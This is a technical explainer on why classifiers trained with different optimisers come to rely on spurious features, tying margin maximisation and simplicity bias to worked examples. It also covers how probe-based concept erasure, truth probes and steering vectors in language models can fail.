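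The table gives worst-group test accuracy. The large batches had 512 or 1,024 examples, and the small ones had 128 images or 32 texts.

| Dataset | SGD, large batches | Adam, large batches | SGD, small batches | Adam, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.4% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 77.2% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 71.2% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | 62.9% | 66.3% | 43.7% | 69.6% |

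Adam has the higher average in every comparison, but the evidence on images is weak. The differences on Waterbirds are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On CelebA, Adam gains almost ten points with large batches, but its results there have a spread of about eight points, and the gain nearly disappears with small batches.

The text results show larger gaps, but SGD's worse overall fit may explain part of them. With small batches, its average accuracy on CivilComments was only 73%, compared with 84% for Adam. Vasudeva and colleagues also tried only one learning rate for SGD in the small-batch text experiments, but two for Adam. They tuned the two optimisers more evenly in the large-batch experiments, where the best settings for Adam used much shorter running averages than the defaults. This brings Adam closer to the simplified version that uses only the signs of the gradients.

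Adam's advantage was clearer on datasets built to contain a strong spurious feature. One task was to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2, with a red patch on every 0 and a green patch on the others. After Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colours at test time, a two-layer network trained with SGD scored 66.6%, and one trained with Adam scored 86%.

In another dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% for the network trained with SGD and 14.2% for the one trained with Adam, so both mostly used the digit. When Vasudeva and colleagues refitted only the last layer on balanced data, these figures rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. The Adam-trained network had evidently learned more about the vehicles in its earlier layers, although its original last layer made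 little use of that information.

Their theoretical explanation concerns a two-layer network and data with two useful features. One class forms a single cluster, and the other forms two clusters on opposite sides of it along the second feature. Gradient descent makes every hidden unit depend only on the first feature, which gives a straight boundary. Adam without running averages makes some units use both features, which gives a bent boundary closer to the best possible one. The proof uses a linear loss and unlimited data, and neither feature is spurious. It supports the idea that Adam uses more of the available features, but it doesn't establish when the extra feature will be the bird rather than a spurious feature such as the background.

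### Muon and the bright pixel

Muon is a newer optimiser that developers have adopted because it trains networks quickly. DeepSeek, for example, used it for DeepSeek-V4. Muon treats the weights of each layer as a matrix and sets all the non-zero singular values of every update to 1. These values measure how strongly the update acts along different perpendicular directions, so making them equal changes weak directions as much as strong ones.

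Gronich and Vardi show that Muon also has its own margin, under conditions like those for Adam. This margin is the lowest score divided by a power of the largest singular value in any of the network's weight matrices. In a linear classifier with two classes, the weights form a single row, whose only singular value is its length, so Muon's margin is the ordinary one. Muon's implicit bias differs from that of gradient descent only in networks whose layers have several rows.

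In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later, while a simplified Muon learns all the patterns at the same speed. If the bird were a stronger pattern than the background, stopping gradient descent early could therefore prevent the network from learning the background, whereas with Muon it would already have learned some of both.

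One experiment tested this with a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. Every training image had one bright pixel whose position identified the digit. The digit's shape also predicted the label perfectly, so there was no minority of images to correct a reliance on the pixel. For testing, the pixel was either removed or moved to the position for a different digit.

With the pixel at its original intensity, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam on digits without the pixel. By the end of training, when the digit and the pixel indicated different answers, the SGD network's answer more often matched the digit, while the Muon network's more often matched the pixel. When Dragutinović and colleagues varied the pixel's intensity, SGD did better with a faint pixel and Muon did better with a bright one.

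A calculation for linear classifiers gives the same pattern. If every signed point is (1, B), gradient descent from zero weights keeps the ratio of spurious to main weight at B throughout training, while the simplified Adam keeps it at 1. Gradient descent therefore relies less on the spurious feature than Adam does when B is below 1, and more when B is above 1. This is only a parallel, because the experiment used a nonlinear network and Muon updates a linear classifier differently from Adam. But both cases suggest that learning features more equally helps when the spurious feature is stronger than the main one and hurts when it is weaker.

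The peak accuracies are what each optimiser could reach if someone stopped training at the best moment, and finding that moment requires test images without the pixel. A person who doesn't know about the spurious feature has no such images and would probably train for longer.

Dragutinović and colleagues dispute earlier claims that SGD's simplicity bias makes it worse than Adam and Muon when the data contain spurious features. Vasudeva and colleagues more cautiously say that neither SGD nor Adam is always better, although all their benchmark results favour Adam. Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "simple". Vasudeva and colleagues mainly use it to mean a linear boundary, but in the pixel experiment it means a feature along which the data vary strongly, so a faint pixel can be simple in the first sense but not the second.

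Both results can be right if the spurious features in the benchmarks are strong. This is plausible because the backgrounds in Waterbirds cover most of each photograph, but the benchmark comparison doesn't measure how strong the features are. Fading the backgrounds in stages and training with each optimiser at every stage would test this more directly.

Neither comparison of optimisers involved training a large language model. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train at that scale with SGD, because training becomes unstable. The practical choice for such models is between Adam and Muon, and the evidence on spurious features is much less informative about that choice than about how either optimiser compares with SGD.

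## Is this the same as the simplicity bias of neural networks?

Many papers attribute a model's reliance on backgrounds to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained models to rely on simple features. In work on linear models, a "simple" feature is usually one with high variance, like a bright pixel or a large stretch of water. In work on neural networks, it is more often one that can separate the classes with a straight boundary. The max-margin preference is closely tied to variance, but it can agree or conflict with a preference for straight boundaries.

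### Simple as high variance

Holstege and colleagues show the link to variance by rewriting the max-margin problem. Suppose the features average zero and are uncorrelated, and feature k has standard deviation σₖ. Divide each feature by its standard deviation and multiply its weight by the same number:

zₖ = xₖ/σₖ and vₖ = σₖwₖ

The scores stay the same, because vₖzₖ = wₖxₖ. The max-margin problem becomes

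minimise over v: Σ vₖ²/σₖ², subject to yₙ(v·zₙ) ≥ 1 for every n

Every rescaled feature has variance 1, so vₖ measures how much feature k typically contributes to a score. The objective is a sum of these squared contributions, each divided by the variance of its feature. (If the features are correlated, we first rotate them onto uncorrelated directions, which doesn't affect the length of w.)

Doubling a feature's scale quadruples its variance, so the same contribution adds only a quarter as much to the squared norm of the weights. This explains the 1/B² term in Puli and colleagues' model, where the background is B times as large as the main feature.

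A feature can also have high variance because it appears in many places. Suppose 100 pixels of water always brighten and darken together, each with variance 1. The direction that weights them equally has variance 100, so a background spread over many pixels can need very little weight even if no single pixel varies much.

Holstege and colleagues find the same preference in logistic regression with a fixed penalty on the squared norm, where the classifier need not reach the maximum margin. They call it the simplicity bias of the max-margin classifier, and they measure a classifier's simplicity by

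wᵀΣw / ‖w‖²

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Apart from a factor close to 1, this is the average squared distance of the training examples from the boundary.

However, the smallest distance can increase while the average distance decreases. In the earlier bird example, the clean classifier puts the hard birds at distance 1 and the obvious birds at distance 5, so the average squared distance is 13. The max-margin classifier puts all of them at 2.12, so the average squared distance is 4.5. By this measure, the max-margin classifier is less simple, even though only it uses the background.

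The variance-weighted objective determines how heavily each contribution is penalized, but the solution also depends on which contributions the examples require to reach the margin. The bird's number has a variance of 13 and the background's only 4, yet the classifier uses the background because it increases the margin on the hard birds. Whitening, which makes all the variances equal, would not move this boundary. High variance is therefore only one reason a max-margin classifier might use a spurious feature.

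### The same preference in regression

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied models that predict a number instead of a class. The label is a weighted sum of the main features plus noise, and the spurious features are related to the label only through their correlation with the main ones. Bombari and Mondelli fit the model by ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus λ‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

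To measure reliance on the spurious features, they keep an example's background but replace its main features with those of an unrelated example, such as replacing a boat at sea with a truck. They then compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. A positive covariance means the background still shifts the output towards the original label, in this case "boat".

With no penalty and more examples than features, this covariance is zero on average. A single set of weights then minimises the squared error, and it differs from the true weights only because of label noise. The penalty changes this because it favours features that need smaller weights.

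For example, suppose the label equals a main feature with variance 1, the background has a correlation of 0.8 with the main feature and a standard deviation of B, and the data are unlimited. The table shows how much each feature contributes to the prediction when it rises by one standard deviation.

| Penalty λ | Main feature, B = 1 | Background, B = 1 | Main feature, B = 10 | Background, B = 10 |
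|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

Without a penalty, the background's scale makes no difference. At λ = 1, a background with B = 10 contributes more than twice as much as the main feature, while one with B = 1 contributes less. A much larger penalty would eventually shrink every contribution to zero.

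Bombari and Mondelli prove an upper limit on how much the model relies on the spurious features. The limit rises with the largest variance of those features in any direction. Their experiments show that reliance itself also rises, which the limit alone doesn't establish. They whitened the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs from CIFAR-10 to different degrees before fitting a model. The more the background's variance was concentrated in a few directions, the more the model relied on the background. They divided by the total variance, so the result isn't just an effect of the background's overall scale.

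The more concentrated backgrounds also gave a lower error on test data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under some conditions on the data, the penalty λ that minimizes ordinary test error lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising with λ. Tuning the penalty on ordinary validation data will therefore tend to produce a model that relies to some extent on the background.

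Neural networks can behave as if they were trained with a penalty even when none is added. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network with a random, fixed first layer and many more hidden units than training examples. Its predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when the explicit penalty λ is 0. The size of this built-in penalty depends on how nonlinear the hidden units' activation function is. In simulations without an explicit penalty, a network with tanh activation relied on the spurious features, while one with a nearly linear activation hardly did.

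A linear classifier on separable data needs no such penalty for variance to matter, because gradient descent already favours the smallest norm.

### Simple as linear

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece. In a "slab" feature, the two classes occupy alternating bands, so the boundary needs more than one. With three bands, for example, one class sits in the middle and the other on both sides.

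In one experiment, networks were trained on one linear feature and 49 "slab" features with five bands each, where any single feature was enough to predict every label. The networks used only the linear feature. Shuffling the values of all the slab features among the examples had no effect on the predictions, while shuffling the linear feature's values reduced the network to guessing. The result was the same with 249 slab features. The slabs were not too hard to learn, because networks trained without the linear feature learned them and reached 100% accuracy.

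The preference also appeared with images that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. This experiment is less clear-cut because the digit's bold white strokes on black may also have higher variance than the differences between a car and a truck.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) uses another definition, in which a network is simple if it depends on only a few directions in the input. The paper proves that when a straight boundary can separate the data, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the single direction that separates them, even if many other, more complex features could together make the classifier more robust. It also reports that networks trained on Waterbirds depend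 on a low-dimensional projection of the input. This is consistent with a preference for the background, but it doesn't establish whether the projection captures the background or the bird.

Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem for a network with one hidden layer, trained on one linear feature, one three-band slab and many noise features. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of features. The linear feature multiplied by the label averages 1. The same product for the slab averages zero, because one class lies in the middle band and the other lies equally often on either side. The first steps therefore increase the weights on the linear feature and barely change those on the slab.

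### When only the background is linear

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar followed this early preference through a longer stretch of training. Each input consists of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they agree. Under this rule, called exclusive-or (XOR), neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in most examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

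These numbers all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so the variance is the same in every direction. If the network prefers the background here, differences in variance can't be the reason.

The network has two layers, and each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU activation). Both layers start from small random weights, and LaBonte and Muthukumar train them together on a fresh batch of examples at every step. They divide training into three phases:

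- **Alignment.** In a very short opening phase, the background weight of each hidden unit takes the same sign as the unit's output weight.
- **Rapid growth.** The background weights then grow geometrically. The weights for the XOR feature also grow geometrically, but the background has a head start of about √d, a factor of ten when there are 100 inputs. By the end of this phase, the network predicts almost every label from the background alone.
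- **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have high scores, so they contribute little to the gradient. The background weights keep growing, though more slowly, and growth in the XOR weights nearly stops.

The theorem covers about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no spurious feature. After those steps, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d increases.

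This conclusion requires the minority to be very small, with a share that falls faster than 1/log d. If the share stays fixed, the background weights eventually reach a level where the errors on minority examples cancel the majority's effect on those weights. In simulations with large enough minorities, the background weights then shrank and some hidden units learned XOR, while others retained the background feature throughout.

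For a simplified network with one hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive how long this takes. Write m for the minority's share. The background's contribution to a score first settles at

g = ln[(1 − m)/m]

which is exactly the log-odds of the label given the background. The unit therefore first makes the best possible prediction from the background alone. The XOR weight then grows at a rate of 2m(1 − m)g. If it starts at 0.01, it overtakes the background weight after a time of about 13 when m = 10%, 59 when m = 1% and 404 when m = 0.1%. (Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.) A rare minority makes the wait much longer but doesn't make it endless.

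Fresh examples at every step probably matter for this recovery. The network can't memorise the minority examples, so it keeps making errors on them until it learns XOR. On a fixed training set, it might memorise them instead, as in the experiments by Bayat and colleagues with added noise features. Errors on those examples would then no longer push the network to learn the main feature.

### What margin theory says about networks

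The margin of a neural network is harder to define than that of a linear classifier. For networks in which multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed power L, researchers use

normalised margin = lowest score / ‖θ‖^L

where θ is the list of all the parameters. Lyu and Li proved in 2020 that gradient training increases this margin in a weak sense, and Lyu and colleagues restate the theorem for continuous-time training. Once the average logistic loss over n examples is below (ln 2)/n, which guarantees that the network classifies every example correctly, the loss goes to zero and the parameters grow without limit. Their direction converges to one that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin.

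As with Adam and Muon, a network can meet these conditions without having the largest possible margin, so early training can affect which classifier it reaches.

Lyu and colleagues found a case where the largest margin and the simplest boundary coincide. They studied two-layer networks with a leaky ReLU activation, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that every example x has a mirror image −x in the other class. On such data, every network with the largest margin is exactly linear, because one can add, for each hidden unit, a second one with the signs of all its parameters flipped. After rescaling, this doesn't lower the margin, and each pair computes a linear function.

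They also prove that training from small enough random weights very probably converges to this linear max-margin classifier, under some technical conditions. The four bird photographs in the earlier example are symmetric in this way, so a leaky ReLU network trained on them should end up with the same boundary as the linear classifier, with equal weight on bird and background. A preference for straight boundaries doesn't prevent this, because the clean boundary and the tilted one are both straight.

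Without symmetry, the two preferences can favour different classifiers. Lyu and colleagues show that adding three examples to any linearly separable dataset is enough to cause this. One lies far out in the direction of the original max-margin weights. The other two lie close to the boundary, on the same side but far apart along it. The distant example dominates early training and turns the hidden units towards that direction. The network then converges to a classifier with a straight boundary, although a bent one would give it a larger margin.

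That straight boundary is the max-margin boundary of the original data, so a network can rely on the spurious feature even when it fails to maximise its margin. If we added the three examples to the bird photographs, the result would again weight bird and background equally.

### Two kinds of margin

Shah and colleagues say that networks rely on simple features even when this leaves a small margin, but they measure the margin as the distance from an example to the boundary. The normalised margin depends on the length of the parameters, and the two measures can favour different boundaries.

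Suppose three points each have a linear feature and a slab feature, in that order. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the label +1, and (−1, 0) has the label −1. A bent boundary can keep all three points at a distance of 1.12, while the best straight boundary keeps them at a distance of 1. To maximize this distance, a classifier should therefore use the slab feature as well as the linear one.

When the margin is normalised by the size of the parameters in a two-layer ReLU network without biases (constants that hidden units can add to their sums), the network with the largest normalised margin uses only the linear feature. This is because a hidden unit with weights of length 1 can output at most 1 on average over the two positive points, and it reaches 1 only if it ignores the slab.

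The answer changes if the linear feature shrinks from ±1 to ±t. A hidden unit that points at one of the two positive points has an average output of ½√(1 + t²) across both. This is larger than t when t is below about 0.58, so the network with the largest normalised margin then uses the slab too. Shah and colleagues say that their theorem still holds when the gap in the linear feature is much smaller than the gap in the slab. In that case, the early preference for linear features does conflict with both kinds of margin.

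Simplicity bias and margin maximisation also conflict on the XOR data. With unlimited data, every example has a twin that differs only in the background. Averaging a network's outputs over each pair of twins removes the effect of the background and keeps every score at least as high as the old minimum. A wide enough network can compute this average without reducing the normalised margin. Using the background therefore doesn't increase the largest achievable margin, even though the network learns the background first.

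### The dispute over the two explanations

Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias can't explain their results. They say it describes only early training, so it doesn't explain why a model fails to learn a better feature later. They also say it is a preference for linear features over nonlinear ones, whereas both the main feature and the background in their data are linear. They attribute the choice between two linear features to the margin. Holstege and colleagues, by contrast, treat the margin preference as a simplicity bias.

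Much of this disagreement is about what "simple" means. If it means linear, the objection about linear features is right, but training can still favour one linear feature over another because it has higher variance. This may have happened in the simulation by Puli and colleagues. Training there probably stopped long before it reached the max-margin classifier, so the result looks more like an early preference for high variance than a preference for the widest margin. Their theorem supports the margin explanation better than the simulation does.

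The objection about timing is stronger. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) also places simplicity bias early in training, when the network may still misclassify some examples. In the XOR simulations with a large minority, the network learned the main feature later.

But an early preference can also last. Shah and colleagues trained networks on a linear feature that predicted only 95% of the labels, together with slab features that predicted all of them. They tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, but even the best networks didn't learn the slabs as a general rule. These networks got at least 98.4% of the training examples right, more than the linear feature alone allows, but only about 95% of the test examples. They had evidently memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature gets wrong.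 Simplicity can explain why they learned the linear feature first, but they may never have needed the slabs because they could memorise the exceptions.

The table compares what each explanation predicts in four cases.

| Data | If models prefer linear features | If they prefer high variance | If they prefer the largest margin | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four bird photographs | No preference | Mostly the bird | Bird and background equally | Gradient descent converges to equal weights |
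| A perfect main feature, a much larger background and enough noise to memorise the minority | No preference | The background | The background | Gradient descent converges to relying more on the background |
| XOR with a linear background and unlimited data | The background | No preference | No gain from the background | The network learns the background first, and XOR later if the minority is large enough |
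| A linear feature with a small gap and a slab with a large one | The linear feature | The slab | Both | The network learns the linear feature first |

For linear classifiers, the margin correctly predicts the long-run outcome, and variance is a useful but incomplete guide to it. For networks, the preference for linear features predicts the order in which they learn features better than the margin does. In the last two rows, "largest margin" refers to a network's normalised margin.

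Waterbirds doesn't separate these explanations well, because its backgrounds probably have high variance and a straight boundary may also be enough to tell many of the water backgrounds from the forest ones. The bright-pixel experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues is more informative. A straight boundary could use the pixel at any brightness, yet whether SGD or Muon did better depended on how bright it was, which suggests that variance matters in networks too.

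## What goes wrong when probes are used to find or remove a concept?

To test whether a language model represents a concept, such as a person's gender, researchers usually fit a linear probe to the model's internal representation. If the probe predicts the concept well, they treat the direction of its weights as the concept's direction, and they sometimes delete that direction so that the model can't use the concept. But a max-margin probe can use any other feature that widens its margin, just as a bird classifier can use the background. Deleting the probe's direction then damages those other features and may leave part of the concept behind.

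### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier whose main task is to predict a person's profession. The concept to remove is gender. The model represents each person by two numbers, one for profession and one for gender, and the classifier uses only the profession number. Removing gender should therefore leave its predictions unchanged.

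One popular method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to predict gender from the representation z.
2. Scale the probe's weight vector to length 1 and call it ŵ.
3. Replace every z with z − (ŵ·z)ŵ, which makes the probe's score zero for everyone.
4. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat.

Suppose the people of one gender are at (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−3, 6), and those of the other gender have the opposite numbers. The sign of the first number gives a person's profession, and the sign of the second gives their gender. A clean gender probe reads only the second number and has a margin of 1, set by the person at (2, 1). The numbers in each of the three pairs add up to 3, so a probe in the direction (1, 1) puts everyone at distance 2.12 from its boundary. This is the max-margin probe, and it weights profession and gender equally.

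Projection then subtracts 1.5 from both numbers of each of these three people (and adds 1.5 for their opposites):

| Before projection | After projection | Profession classifier |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | Still right |
| (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | Now wrong |
| (−3, 6) | (−4.5, 4.5) | Still right |

Projection lowers the profession classifier's accuracy from 100% to 67%, even though the classifier's weights are unchanged. The profession number it receives is now half the difference between the old profession and gender numbers. For example, two people at (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same profession number, but projection changes it to −0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The classifier now gives them different answers because their gender numbers differ, even though projection was meant to make it fair.

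A second round of projection makes things worse. After the first round, all the points lie on one line, and a new probe along that line still predicts gender better than chance. Projecting out that direction moves every point to (0, 0), which erases all the remaining information.

### Theorem 3.2

Theorem 3.2 of Kumar and colleagues generalises this example. It uses the assumptions of their Lemma 3.1, which gives conditions under which a max-margin probe must use the main features, and it has two conclusions.

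The first is that one round of projection damages the main features and later rounds can't repair them. If the probe has weights ŵ_main and ŵ_concept on the two kinds of feature, the main features become

z_main − (ŵ_main·z_main + ŵ_concept·z_concept) ŵ_main

so they now contain part of the concept whenever both weights are nonzero. The concept features likewise pick up part of the main ones. If the probe uses only main features, which Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely, projection damages those and doesn't touch the concept at all. Later rounds can't undo the damage because projection makes different representations identical. In the example, (1, 2) and (−0.5, 0.5) belong to different professions but end up at the same point.

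The other conclusion is that enough rounds can destroy the entire representation. Each round shortens it if the new probe isn't a combination of earlier ones and the representation has some component in that probe's direction.

This second conclusion depends little on spurious correlation. A max-margin probe's weight vector is a weighted sum of its training examples, so after a projection it is perpendicular to every direction already removed. Each round therefore removes one more dimension, and d rounds remove all of a d-dimensional representation, however clean the probes are. The practical concern is how early the main features disappear.

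### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal takes place while the model is training. An encoder turns the input into a representation, a main classifier predicts the profession from it, and a probe tries to predict the gender. The three parts train together as follows:

1. The probe adjusts its weights to lower its own loss on gender.
2. The main classifier adjusts its weights to lower the loss on profession.
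3. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower the profession loss and raise the probe's loss.

A gradient-reversal layer sits between the encoder and the probe. It passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation, so the encoder's updates push up the probe's loss. Training is meant to produce an encoder that discards gender and keeps everything useful for predicting profession.

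A probe can do equally badly on two encoders even when only one of them uses gender. In the earlier bird example, let the two numbers stand for profession and gender, so that people are at (1, 2), (5, −2) and the opposite points. The encoder must reduce each person to a single number. It can output the profession number alone, or the sum of the two numbers divided by √2.

| | Profession only | Profession plus gender |
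|---|---|---|
| Profession accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Profession margin | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Gender probe's accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest average logistic loss the gender probe can reach | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The gender probe in this table multiplies the encoder's output by a weight and predicts gender from the sign. For each person, the two encoders' outputs have the same sign, so the probe's accuracy can't be used to choose between them. The encoder that uses gender has the larger margin on profession, so max-margin training selects it.

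The last row shows a more serious problem for the method. With the clean encoder, people whose output is ±5 have the gender opposite to the one their profession suggests, and the probe can use this to lower its loss. Adding gender to the output moves everybody to ±2.12, so the probe can no longer tell these people apart from the rest. Because training rewards a high probe loss, both parts of the training objective favour the wrong encoder here. That encoder's output contains no information about gender on this training set, yet it depends on gender as much as on profession, and the encoder would misclassify a new person at (1, −2). So a representation can depend on a concept even when nobody can predict the concept from it.

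### Theorem 3.3

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues gives the general result for an encoder made of a frozen part, which outputs separate main and concept features, and a trainable linear layer. A linear main classifier and a linear probe follow this layer. The result requires that the concept features predict the concept perfectly and that the main task satisfies the conditions of Lemma B.1, the counterpart of Lemma 3.1 for an ordinary classifier. Under these conditions, some encoder that depends on the concept gives the main classifier a wider margin than the clean encoder does, while the probe's accuracy stays the same.

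That much shows only that the probe's accuracy can't rule out the wrong encoder. A second claim, that the combined adversarial objective actually prefers it, needs two more assumptions:

- On every margin point of the clean main classifier, the concept label equals the main label.
- The concept features of those margin points predict the main label more strongly than the concept features of the probe's own margin points predict the concept, after multiplying the latter by the size of the probe's weight.

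The second assumption is hard to check in advance because the probe's weight changes during training. Even when both assumptions hold, the proof shows only that training would move away from the clean encoder, not where it would end up.

Assuming that the first part of the network is frozen is a more serious limit, because ordinary adversarial training can change the whole network. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments for networks that don't meet their assumptions. They also conjecture that every probe-based removal method will fail in similar ways, but prove this only for these two methods.

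### What happened on real text

The experiments, from 2022, used three real datasets and an artificial one:

| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race |

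Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, for the real datasets and added up fixed word vectors for Synthetic-Text. They made several versions of each dataset with different values of κ, the fraction of examples on which the main label and the concept label agree. The two labels are unrelated when κ is 0.5 and always agree when κ is 1.

To measure reliance on the concept, they defined a spuriousness score:

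spuriousness score = | 1 − (accuracy on the minority group) / (clean classifier's accuracy on the minority group) |

If a clean classifier gets 80% of the minority right and the classifier under test gets 60%, the score is 0.25. The clean accuracy was estimated by training on a subset in which the concept has only one value, so the concept can't help predict the label. Swapping the roles of the concept and the label gives a score for the probe.

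The score is imperfect because minority accuracy can be low for other reasons. A classifier that guesses at random doesn't use the concept, but it would score 0.44 if a clean classifier got 90% of the minority right. On Synthetic-Text, Kumar and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the length of a sentence and measuring how far the predicted probability moved. This measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the score.

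Null-space projection lowered the accuracy of classifiers that were clean to begin with. On Synthetic-Text, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance, at every value of κ, and it fell sooner when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance at every value except 0.5, where the concept and the label were uncorrelated. On the two Twitter datasets, it ended below 60%. The MultiNLI exception is the most informative result, because removing enough dimensions would eventually ruin a classifier at any κ. It suggests that when the concept and the label were correlated, the probes were removing the main features along with the concept.

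Stopping when the main classifier's accuracy starts to drop, as people who use the method commonly do, doesn't solve the problem. On Synthetic-Text with κ = 0.8, accuracy started to drop at the seventh projection. At that point, changing the sentence length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. This is the mixing that Theorem 3.2 describes. The main classifier stayed frozen in these tests, so it couldn't adjust to the mixed features. A classifier retrained after each round might lose less accuracy.

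These results also undermine amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept with null-space projection and checking whether accuracy drops. The projection lowered the clean classifiers' accuracy even though they did not use the concept.

Kumar and colleagues compared adversarial removal with ordinary training over 20 passes through the data, using the adversarial strength that best removed the concept. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the spuriousness score at every κ but left it well above zero. On the Twitter datasets, it made no significant difference. On Synthetic-Text, the score was zero after ordinary training but nonzero after adversarial removal. When they started from a clean MultiNLI classifier, which had a low score, adversarial removal raised the score at every κ.

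The MultiNLI probe's accuracy levelled off near κ instead of falling to 50%. The main features alone predict the concept with accuracy κ, so a perfect removal would have had the same result. Earlier work had treated a probe's success after removal as proof that removal had failed. Kumar and colleagues object that a representation can contain a feature that the classifier doesn't use, so they recommend checking instead that a removal method does not make a clean classifier start using the concept.

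### A good classifier can point the wrong way

The gender probe went wrong because profession helped to predict gender on its margin points. A logistic regression probe can also miss a concept's direction even when no other feature is related to the concept, as *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out. That paper looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in the LLaMA-2 language models.

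The argument concerns features whose directions aren't perpendicular. Suppose truth adds (2, 0) to a statement's representation and falsehood subtracts it, while another feature, unrelated to truth, adds or subtracts (1, 1). True statements are then at (3, 1) and (1, −1), and false ones at (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). On separable data, logistic regression converges to the max-margin direction, which here is (1, −1), 45 degrees from the truth direction and perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

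This probe works very well as a classifier, since it ignores the irrelevant feature and has a margin of 1.41, compared with 1 for a probe along the truth direction. But it is a poor guide to what truth adds to the representation. Raising a false statement's score to that of the average true one would require adding (2, −2), which changes the truth feature by the right amount but also shifts the other feature. Projecting out (1, −1) doesn't remove truth either, since it leaves one kind of true statement at (2, 2) and one kind of false statement at (−2, −2).

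Marks and Tegmark propose a simpler probe, whose direction runs from the average representation of false statements to the average representation of true ones. In the example, this difference of means is (4, 0), exactly along the truth direction. To classify new statements from the same source, they adjust this direction using the covariance of the data. The adjustment is a form of whitening, and it restores the tilt that helps classification.

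To find out which directions the models use, the researchers fitted probes on one kind of statement, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and then shifted the model's internal state along each direction while it judged claims about Spanish words. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

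| Training statements | Model | Logistic regression: false to true, true to false | Difference of means: false to true, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 13B | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | 13B | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 |
| Number comparisons ("larger than") | 13B | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 |
| Cities | 70B | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 70B | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
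| Number comparisons ("larger than") | 70B | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |

The difference of means has a much larger effect in every row for the 13-billion-parameter model, but its advantage on the 70-billion-parameter model is small and sometimes reversed. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the gap on the smaller model.

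As a control, Marks and Tegmark also fitted a difference-of-means probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text, without using true or false statements. On the 13-billion-parameter model, its effects on the model's output were 0.70 and 0.54, even though such probes did worse than chance on some true/false datasets. The effects may be large because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements. A large effect on the output therefore doesn't prove that a direction represents truth specifically.

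A difference of means also doesn't work for every concept. People often use one as a steering vector, which they add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied steering vectors on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality, and found that they worked more reliably when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. When no single direction approximates the behaviour well, estimating the direction differently is unlikely to help much.

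### Can erasure avoid the problem by not using a probe?

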